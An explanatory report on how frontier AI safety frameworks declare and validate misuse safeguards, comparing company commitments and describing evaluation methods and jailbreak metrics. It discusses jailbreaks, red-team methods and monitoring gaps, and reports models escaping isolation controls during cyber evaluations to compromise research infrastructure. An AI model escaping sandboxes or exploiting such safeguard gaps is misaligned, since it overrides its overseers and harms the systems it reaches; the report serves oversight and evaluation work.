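# Declared and validated safeguards in frontier AI safety frameworks

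## What counts as declaring a safeguard and what counts as validating it

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, would each publish a framework. In the text they signed, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and keep checking whether their measures were adequate.

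Twelve companies had published frameworks when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework) and cover different risks, most often biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Some also cover loss of control, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

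In most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards, and describes those safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce a risk; many companies call it a "mitigation". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal in which, if measured risk reaches a certain level, measured control must reach a matching level. The company should also be able to explain why that level of control keeps the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, within what it will tolerate.

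Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company judges the associated risks "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards starting in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model at that level, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

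A safeguard is declared when a document lists it for a risk category, regardless of the evidence for it. It is validated when adversarial testing has shown that the version the company deploys meets a stated target. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a table that pairs risks with safeguards. For AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, the declared safeguards are filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first published set, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those filters, several ways of looking for weaknesses, and security controls.

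### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training takes place before release, after a model has learned from a large body of text. Developers use examples and ratings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concedes that this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying ability. Users still find inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals, and people who can retrain the model have sometimes removed the refusals with a few dozen examples. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but much of what would help someone make a weapon is also useful for vaccine research.

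Filters check the text going into and out of a model. One program, often a smaller AI model, scores what the user types, and another scores the reply. Some systems score the reply while the model is still writing it, so the service can cut it off. Developers must choose how strict to make the filters, since stricter ones let less harmful material through but also turn away biology students. Some developers use a probe, a cheaper kind of filter that measures the model's internal activity instead of checking its words. They generally have to retrain the probe for each new model version.

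Usage monitoring is slower than filtering but looks at more. Automated systems scan stored conversations and pass suspicious ones to heavier systems or human reviewers. The company can then end the session, ban the account or, in severe cases, contact the police. Monitoring can pick up patterns that a filter misses, but often only after the user has received the answer, and human review is hard to scale.

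Access checks determine who gets which version of a model. A company may verify identities, release a model to a few partners first, or give vetted medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions. The last arrangement is useful, but it deliberately exempts those researchers from some of the filtering, so the protection in their case is only as good as the vetting.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who steals them can run the model privately, with no filter and no account to ban, so every other safeguard against misuse depends on keeping the weights secure. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes plans for controls such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights and using decoy weights to detect intruders.

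A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may itself be the attacker. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups the measures against this threat under monitoring, alignment and security. Monitoring means watching what models do and, where possible, how they reason. Alignment is training that makes harmful action less likely. Security limits what a model can reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

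Developers combine these measures because none of them is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls current techniques "all flawed". It says that layers offer much stronger protection than any single technique, but that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world.

### From a line in a document to evidence

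Seven statements about a safeguard are easy to run together:

1. The company has listed it in a document.
2. The company has built it.
3. The company has switched it on in every product.
4. Someone has tested it in parts.
5. Someone has tested it end to end in production.
6. Outsiders have confirmed the result.
7. Someone has tested it again since the last change.

The order can vary. Outsiders sometimes test a single part, and a company may run test attacks on the whole system before measuring its parts. But no statement on the list guarantees that the one below it is true.

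A company may list a safeguard that it has not yet built. In October 2024, Anthropic published "non-binding descriptions" of four layers of protection for future models: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. It said that its teams were still building them. Other documents are less clear, and a reader who skims them can mistake a planned safeguard for an existing one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

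A finished safeguard may cover only part of what the company runs. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it thought riskiest, and that its monitoring efforts "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" (inference is the running of a trained model). This case concerns research systems, but customer products can have the same gap. One likely reason is the extra computing required, since OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, by November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools. That is a good deal better than before, but outsiders cannot see what remains unmonitored.

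A safeguard can run for months without anyone learning whether it works. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced other safeguards for these evaluations, so the incident is strong evidence about the isolation but weak evidence about the full set of protections that customers encounter.

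Safeguards can be tested in parts without being tested as a whole. A component test examines one safeguard alone, such as a filter run on a fixed set of prompts. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and shows engineers which piece is weak. In an end-to-end test, the attacker faces every layer together, from access checks to account bans, and tries to reach a harmful result. The Frontier Model Forum gives the main reason for doing both, which is that parts that work in isolation can still produce weaknesses in combination. A poor component score can also make the system look worse than it is, since monitoring may catch an attack that the filter missed.

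Who attacks a system and how they do it matter as much as what they attack. A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is revised by the red team as the target responds, as a determined criminal would do. Many red teams aim to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to help with most harmful requests in a risk area. Each study sets its own cut-off for "most", so two reports of "no universal jailbreak found" may not mean the same thing.

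The system tested also has to match production, the live service that customers use, with its real settings. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside testers worked for several months on snapshots of GPT-4o, taken at different stages of training and safety work, before OpenAI released it. Testing snapshots is a sensible way to find faults early, but it cannot establish how the finished service behaves. Some developers give testers more access than they expect a real attacker to have, which makes a good result more reassuring, provided that the test uses the same safeguards as production.

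A safeguard tested only by the company that developed it has not been independently confirmed. The company chooses what to test, when to stop looking and what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even internal teams acting in complete good faith may have organisational blind spots. Third-party verification, in which a body the developer does not control checks the developer's claim, can find things that insiders missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider who sees only a summary of the company's results can confirm much less.

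Confirmation that a safeguard works can go out of date as companies replace models, adjust filters and add products, and as attackers learn. Stelling and colleagues point out that new methods of attack may call for new safeguards even if the model's abilities stay the same. One way to keep up is a purple-team exercise, in which attackers and defenders share information, fix the problems they find and test again.

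Validation, as defined above, needs a stated target, because without one a company can describe any result as a success. The test also has to match the claim. An adversarial test of the live filter alone can validate a narrow claim about the filter, but the claim that matters in a framework is usually that users will not get dangerous help, and validating that claim takes an end-to-end test. The definition does not require outside confirmation, but such confirmation affects how much others should believe the result.

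A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" for training OpenAI's most advanced models, meaning that the company is working towards them but does not yet have them.

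### An invented example: the biology filter

Suppose a company publishes a framework that lists a biology filter as a safeguard against biological weapons misuse. The statement "we list a biology filter" is true that day, even though the filter is still only a design and a half-built prototype.

Six months later the engineers finish the biology filter, and the company can truthfully announce that it has built one. The filter runs in the chat app. The company also sells the model through an API and inside a coding assistant, but the teams that run those products have left the filter off because it slows replies.

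After an internal complaint, the developer turns the safeguard on everywhere, although no one has yet measured what it blocks. Meanwhile, the product team has set it to block only the most blatant requests because biology teachers kept complaining.

So the company tests the filter. Its staff write 1,000 dangerous prompts, tighten the settings, and find that the filter blocks 980. They ran this component test honestly and the figure is correct, but they wrote the prompts in one afternoon and never reworded one after the filter blocked it. A red team then opens ordinary customer accounts and works on the live service for two weeks. It gets answers that the company's biologists consider dangerous, even though the filter still blocks 980 of the original 1,000 prompts. The monitoring system had flagged the accounts on the second day, but the alert went to a queue that nobody read.

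The company staffs the queue, retrains the filter and sets a target that a skilled red team should fail to get a dangerous answer in 200 hours of work. The next end-to-end test meets the target, so the company describes the safeguard as validated. An outside laboratory then repeats the test with different specialists and gets a dangerous answer in 30 hours. The company reported its own test accurately, but the test missed the weakness because the company's testers and the filter's designers shared the same idea of which topics were dangerous.

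After another round of repairs, the laboratory confirms that the system now meets the target. In spring the company replaces the model with a more capable one. Replies that used to be too vague to help anybody are now precise, and the filter, whose settings haven't changed, lets some of them through. The laboratory's confirmation still holds for the old system, but customers can no longer use that system.

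### Why a table of safeguards shows only coverage

The entry in the company's framework would have stayed the same throughout. An entry in a table that maps safeguards to risks shows that the company has named at least one measure for a given risk. This has some use, since an empty cell reveals a risk for which the company has named none. But an entry doesn't show how many attacks the measure stops, how much work it takes to bypass, or which products have it.

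Comparisons between companies have the same problem. METR's table of which elements appear in which frameworks shows safeguards on deployed models in all twelve. METR correctly presents this as a finding about the documents. Stelling and colleagues score frameworks in far more detail, but they list among their limitations that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that what a company writes may not match what it does.

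In the biology row of its table, Anthropic goes beyond coverage and says a developer should make "a strong argument" that its safeguards are hard to bypass reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, though it says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The table does not include the argument or the test results behind it, so a reader has to look for them elsewhere.

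Adding more safeguards to a cell also does not show how much protection they provide together. Suppose three layers each let through one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the others, one in ten gets through, and the extra layers add no protection. The table has the same three entries in both cases, so someone has to attack the three layers together to find out which case applies.

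## What the published frameworks commit companies to

A table of safeguards cannot show how well they work, but in the surrounding text a company can promise to test them, reach a stated result and let someone else check. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI read twelve frameworks line by line, scored them on these promises and many others, and found few that an outsider could hold a company to.

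### How the companies scored

Their marking scheme borrows from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them (where safeguards mostly belong), and governs the whole process. They weight individual criteria by importance. They scored twelve companies, and for each of the 780 scores they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

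Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published no framework to score.

The authors also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best passage on every criterion from its competitors' frameworks. That is three times the median, so a typical company could improve a great deal by copying. The authors describe a full score as an aspiration, not as current or achievable practice.

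The overall score includes many criteria that have little to do with testing safeguards, such as whether the board has a risk committee. A few are more relevant to validation, which requires a stated target and evidence that the company has met it.

No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for misuse safeguards, such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%". Companies scored higher on targets stated in words. OpenAI got 75% for naming three aims: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting some access to vetted users. Anthropic got 50% for requiring that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Meta got 10% because it referred to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

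But a numerical criterion helps only if the company also specifies who attacks, for how long, and which system they face. The other example given of a good target is a refusal rate above 99%. A company could meet that target by testing on a fixed list of prompts that nobody rewords, much as the hypothetical biology filter blocked 980 prompts out of 1,000.

Six companies scored 25% on proof that their misuse safeguards meet their targets, and no company scored higher. Amazon and Microsoft earned their 25% by promising to evaluate their models again with the safeguards in place. Meta promised stress tests, but only for "models that are not being considered for external release", which excludes the models the public will use.

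Only two of the twelve companies, OpenAI and G42, described any process for outside verification of these safeguards. Both made the process optional, and each scored 25%. All twelve companies scored 0% on a related criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

Companies wrote more precisely about protecting model weights than about safeguards against misuse. Amazon had the highest score for security measures, 74%, with nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. The highest score for misuse safeguards was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, while people who build filters and refusal training have no equivalent.

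### How one score came about

One of the 65 criteria is whether outsiders verify that a company's misuse safeguards are good enough. Anthropic scored 10% on it. Under the relevant passage, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would seek outside input "in the process of developing and conducting capability and safeguards assessments".

The rating scale gives 0% to a company that does not mention the matter, 10% to one that barely acknowledges it, and 25% to one that partly addresses it with few details. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Anthropic mentioned both outsiders and safeguards, so it deserved more than the lowest score, but it received only 10% because it promised expert advice on how to run tests and did not promise that anyone would confirm the results. OpenAI did slightly more and received 25%. It described a process for outside checks, but could decide not to use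 it.

Another reader might have given Anthropic 25%, and the paper acknowledges that the boundaries are not always sharp. One researcher proposed the scores for three of the groups, another proposed those for governance, and two more reviewed all of them for consistency. The reasoning is public, so readers can see where they disagree. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Even without favouritism, a company advised by the people who designed the marking scheme was likely to do well under it.

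A larger limit is that the study covers companies' promises, not their conduct. xAI, for example, promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a public account of a model's abilities and tests. The study also excludes model cards and research papers because these may describe something a company did once and then dropped. A company that tests its safeguards thoroughly and publishes the results therefore gets no credit unless its framework promises to do so.

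AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind hedged more of its sentences than Meta did.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, used the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers to compare how five of these companies treat risk. It gave no scores in this comparison, but its reading of the 2025 texts was similar. It found that Anthropic described its safeguards as "high-level outcomes" without measurable protocols, that OpenAI gave "only illustrative examples", and that xAI's safeguards did not correspond to its own thresholds. It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

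Unlike SaferAI, the institute also looked at what companies had published about particular models, and found more detail there. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 was much more specific than its framework, and described several layers of protection against biological and chemical misuse, from refusal training to action against individual accounts.

### Where companies write "will" and where they write "may"

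Anthropic and Google have rewritten their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April. The OpenAI text below comes from version 2 (April 2025), the version SaferAI scored. The Meta and xAI text comes from their frameworks of July and August 2025, and either company may have revised its framework since.

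| Company and version | Firm wording on testing safeguards | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Will maintain protections that include red-teaming and bug bounties; will discuss the effectiveness of its safeguards in regular Risk Reports | "Specifics may change"; "will work toward" outside review of the reports |
| Google, 3.1 | Will use "threat modeling, empirical testing, and other sources of information" | The assessment of remaining risk "could take into account" how well safeguards work |
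| OpenAI, 2 | Requires "robust and effective safeguards" before it deploys a model at the High threshold | Lists "potential safeguard efficacy assessments" |
| Meta, 1.1 | Will stress-test safeguards on models it does not plan to release | Chooses safeguards case by case, from examples |
| xAI, August 2025 | Measures safety on public benchmarks | "May" share unredacted documents with outside red teams |

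Google's "will" applies to every model that reaches one of its misuse thresholds, so Google does promise some testing. But it lists the kinds of test only as examples ("automated evaluations, red teaming"), so a run of automated prompts with no human attacker would arguably satisfy the wording. Read literally, the "could" lets Google judge the remaining risk without considering how well the safeguards work. Google seems very unlikely to do that, but it would not be breaking a promise if it did.

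Google is much firmer about sign-off and releases a model to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". In judging that risk, Google may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If one does, Google could find its own risk acceptable without having improved anything.

Google has changed its wording on updates twice. In version 2.0, it wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" and revised ideas of the threat. In version 3.0, which SaferAI scored, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Version 3.1 drops "if deemed necessary" but keeps "may". More substantially, version 3.1 adds a lower set of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as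 misaligned models. Google will now also assess the remaining risk of models that reach these thresholds. This widens the range of models it has to examine, but the tests are no better defined.

Anthropic has changed its commitments more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic also dropped a less noticed requirement. In its notes on the October 2024 version, it wrote that for any system open to the general public "we still require passing intensive red-teaming". In version 3.4, Anthropic says it will continue red-teaming but sets no standard to pass. The demanding standard, a strong argument that the safeguards are hard to get round, is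 now among its recommendations for the whole industry.

In exchange, Anthropic promises to publish more. Every three to six months it will issue a Risk Report covering its current safeguards, their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and noteworthy cases where its practice departed from the previous report. This may well be better for outsiders than the earlier requirement that a model pass red-teaming, because Anthropic both designed that test and judged the results.

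The new policy also includes a commitment relevant to the criterion on which all twelve companies scored zero. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report must keep confidential information secret, but otherwise they "will not be restricted in what they can publish", including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic would probably now score above zero on this criterion under SaferAI's scheme.

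Anthropic seldom has to invite outside reviewers. Its policy requires a review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also demand a review, though that review may stay private. Reviewers are asked to judge the report's information and reasoning, but not to attack the safeguards themselves. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its policy, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

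Alongside the policy, Anthropic keeps a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026. The goal concerned the testers' skill rather than the filters' strength, but it had a deadline and a standard for measuring success, which is more than the frameworks usually include.

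OpenAI's framework centers on a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what that means in practice. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, their measured effect and the remaining risk. An internal advisory group reviews the report, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, "including accepting residual risks". The procedure is sensible, but OpenAI does not state how sure the group must be that the safeguards are sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* likewise argues that the safeguard sections mostly omit any "level of assurance" and so commit the company to little.

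OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework sets out how it will "show externally" that its safeguards suffice, a promise that many of its competitors do not make. But it will bring in outside testers only if it judges that this is necessary and that "high quality third-party testing is available". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

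xAI made the plainest retreat. In February 2025 it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. Six months later the commitment had gone, and xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications. Reading a document is no substitute for attacking a system. Meta, for its part, was firm about what happens after release. It would observe how its models behave in use, judge from this whether its safeguards were adequate, and then, it wrote, "We will update our Framework based on these observations." The firm promise there is to revise the document.

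### Why companies keep the wording loose

The companies' case has merit, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's early record. Its first policy required a round of evaluations every three months and named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late, which gave its teams time to improve the tests. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks with better ones without first amending the policy, as on one reading it should have. Anthropic found that the three-month deadline led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months.

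Those tests measured what models can do, but tests of safeguards have the same problem. A red-teaming protocol fixed in 2024 would miss whatever attackers have learned since. Anthropic now calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Google says it cannot always foresee which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science "is still developing".

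Companies also point to their competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point that fixed thresholds could penalise a company whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. These are serious reasons not to promise to stop, but much weaker reasons not to promise to test, because a company can run a red team and publish the outcome without giving up its place in the market.

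Companies also use the immaturity of the science to justify more than it can. If nobody knows the best way to attack a safeguard, a company has reason to leave the method open, but not to leave open whether anyone attacks the safeguard before release. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the best available passages on governance would earn 75%, against a median of 20%, which suggests that good practice exists and most companies have not adopted it. On risk analysis, which includes measurable targets for safeguards, even the best passages would earn only 39%, so the methods may not exist yet. Companies can fairly cite immature science when they lack numerical targets, but letting an outside tester publish requires no new science.

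Loosely worded commitments are hard to check. In the invented example of the biology filter, the outside laboratory could show that the company had fallen short because the company had set a target in hours. If the company had promised only to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level, it could have answered that it foresaw such cases and accepted them, and the laboratory could not have proved otherwise. Precise wording matters more now that laws in California and the EU refer to frameworks, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague commitment.

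It is also hard to tell from a revised framework whether a company dropped a commitment because it had found something better or because the commitment had become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that xAI and Google made in 2025. Google's version 3.1 ends with a list of changes but gives few reasons for them. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it gave up its promise to pause, so critics could respond to its reasoning.

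Anthropic acknowledges a difficulty with its own approach: if each developer argues for its safety in its own way, their standards for a good argument may be very different. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Stelling and colleagues allow for something similar, since an auditor who can see what a company did can hold it to account even where the public text says "may", which would make loose wording less harmful. Anthropic's outside reviewers partly fill this role, but in most cases Anthropic still decides whether to call them in.

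## How a safeguard test is designed and what its numbers mean

A company that promises only to reduce a risk to an "acceptable" level gives its testers nothing to measure. In February 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from most of the leading developers, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a procedure for setting a target and collecting evidence on whether safeguards meet it. It covers misuse safeguards, meaning technical measures that stop users from getting a model to provide harmful information or take harmful actions, and comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

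### AISI's five steps

AISI first asks the developer to turn each prohibition in its usage policy into a requirement for its safeguards. For example, a rule that customers may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a trained chemist, so the test has no clear pass mark unless the attacker is specified.

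Next, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, limit what users can get from the service. Access safeguards keep attackers off the service. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time, for example by finding and patching new jailbreaks. The procedure does not cover theft of the model's weights.

The developer then gathers evidence. It can red-team the whole system or single parts, run fixed sets of prompts, or use other AI models to search for weaknesses. AISI considers it important to involve outsiders, either to collect evidence themselves or to assess the developer's evidence.

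The fourth step is to plan regular retesting, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside critics and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The order matters, because a developer that writes down its requirement first will find it harder to adjust the requirement to suit the result. But AISI sets no pass mark, so a developer could complete all five steps with a requirement so easy that almost any filter would meet it.

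### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

The AI Security Institute (AISI) returned to this problem later in 2025 with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which covers what a developer should measure and how good the result must be for a given level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out one answer for an imaginary developer that wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, T. The unit could be deaths or financial damage per year. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards causing large-scale harm.

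Experts first write a set of requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. They can reword a request, split it up, or start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards, then combines these curves into one trend.

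The accuracy of the estimate depends on the testers, so Clymer and colleagues specify how to hire and pay them. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than their peers. The contractors own no shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain from a release. They have everything a novice attacker would have, including cash and access to black markets where people sell jailbreaks. These conditions make it reasonable to assume the testers are at least as capable as a novice, but not that they match a well-funded group.

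The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would slow the testers down and make the results erratic. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get back in past the identity checks. This method is a compromise between a component test and an end-to-end test. It treats a ban as only a delay, which probably understates its effect, since some attackers would give up.

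The next step is to turn the delay into risk. The calculation uses these quantities:

- a: the number of attempts per year
- D: the average damage from a successful attempt
- f(t): how long attackers are willing to keep going, as a probability distribution over time t
- p₀(t), p₁(t) and p₂(t): the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one
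- Q: the number of dangerous requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant
- E(r): the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, which comes from the red team

The risk without the assistant, the risk with the protected assistant, and the difference between them are:

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

Added risk = R₂ − R₀

Each integral is the average chance of success, taken over how long attackers persist. (The paper prints the unprotected curve in its formula for R₀, apparently by mistake, since its definitions call for p₀.) A final equation connects the red team's result to the protected curve:

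p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Someone who would reach a given point after r/Q days with an unprotected assistant reaches it E(r) later with a protected one.

As an invented example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year, each success would kill 1,000 people, and half of the attackers give up after 40 days and half after 80. The red team finds that the safeguards double the time everything takes. An attacker with the protected assistant then gets as far in 80 days as one with the unprotected assistant gets in 40. Similarly, 40 days with the protected assistant is equivalent to 20 days with the unprotected one, which gives a 0.2% chance of success.

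| | Chance of success at 40 days | Chance of success at 80 days | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 3% | 200 |
| Protected assistant | 0.2% | 1% | 60 |

The protected assistant adds 55 expected deaths a year (60 − 5), compared with 195 for the unprotected one. The developer can release the protected assistant if T is 100, but not if T is 50. The safeguards in this example reduce the risk because people lose patience and give up before they succeed, not because the safeguards stop anyone outright.

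The red team measures only one of the inputs, the delay. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. If there were twenty attempts a year instead of ten, every figure in the last column would double. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Still, a developer that uses such a model has to write down its guesses, so others can dispute them.

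The model also makes six assumptions:

1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers ask a protected assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would an unprotected one.
6. They want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

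The paper concedes that some of these assumptions are false but argues that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This seems hardest for the second assumption, because a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, raising the number of attempts just as the delay disappears.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It then keeps testing, because far more people will look for weaknesses once the assistant is public. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

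To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass T, because even with full help a novice needs time to finish. The answer would be different for an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. This gap is serious for cyberattacks, some of which take much less time to prepare than a biological weapon.

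### What the common measures leave out

Most published results are not based on a risk model. They report one or two simpler measures, each of which omits something a reader would want to know.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get harmful help. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports it as the "chance of a break within one attempt". On requests for help with chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Real attackers can try more than once, and if their attempts were independent, they would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These figures are rough, because one person's attempts are unlikely to be independent, but they show how much the number of permitted attempts matters.

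The rate also depends on which attacks the testers choose. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports harmful answers to 0.3% of plain requests and up to 99.4% of requests under attack. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measures this kind of difference with its "Resilience Gap", the fall in a model's safety score under attack. In its example, a model that drops from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points. A model that drops from 30% to 25% has a gap of only five points but is much less safe.

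A success rate also doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, even though it would be useless to biology students. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Another approach is to measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, in expert hours or money. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that AISI's testers had broken every system they tried, though some took far more work than others. If every system breaks eventually, the amount of work is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ranks models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak them reliably.

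The effort needed to find a jailbreak depends on who is looking, and luck plays a large part when a team finds only one or two. The measure also covers only the first attacker's effort. If that person posts the method online, everyone else can use it without repeating the work. The result also depends on how a team defines a "universal" jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues require a method to produce the same answers as unrestricted access would, which is much stricter than requiring some help on most requests. A team using the strict definition will report more hours for the same system.

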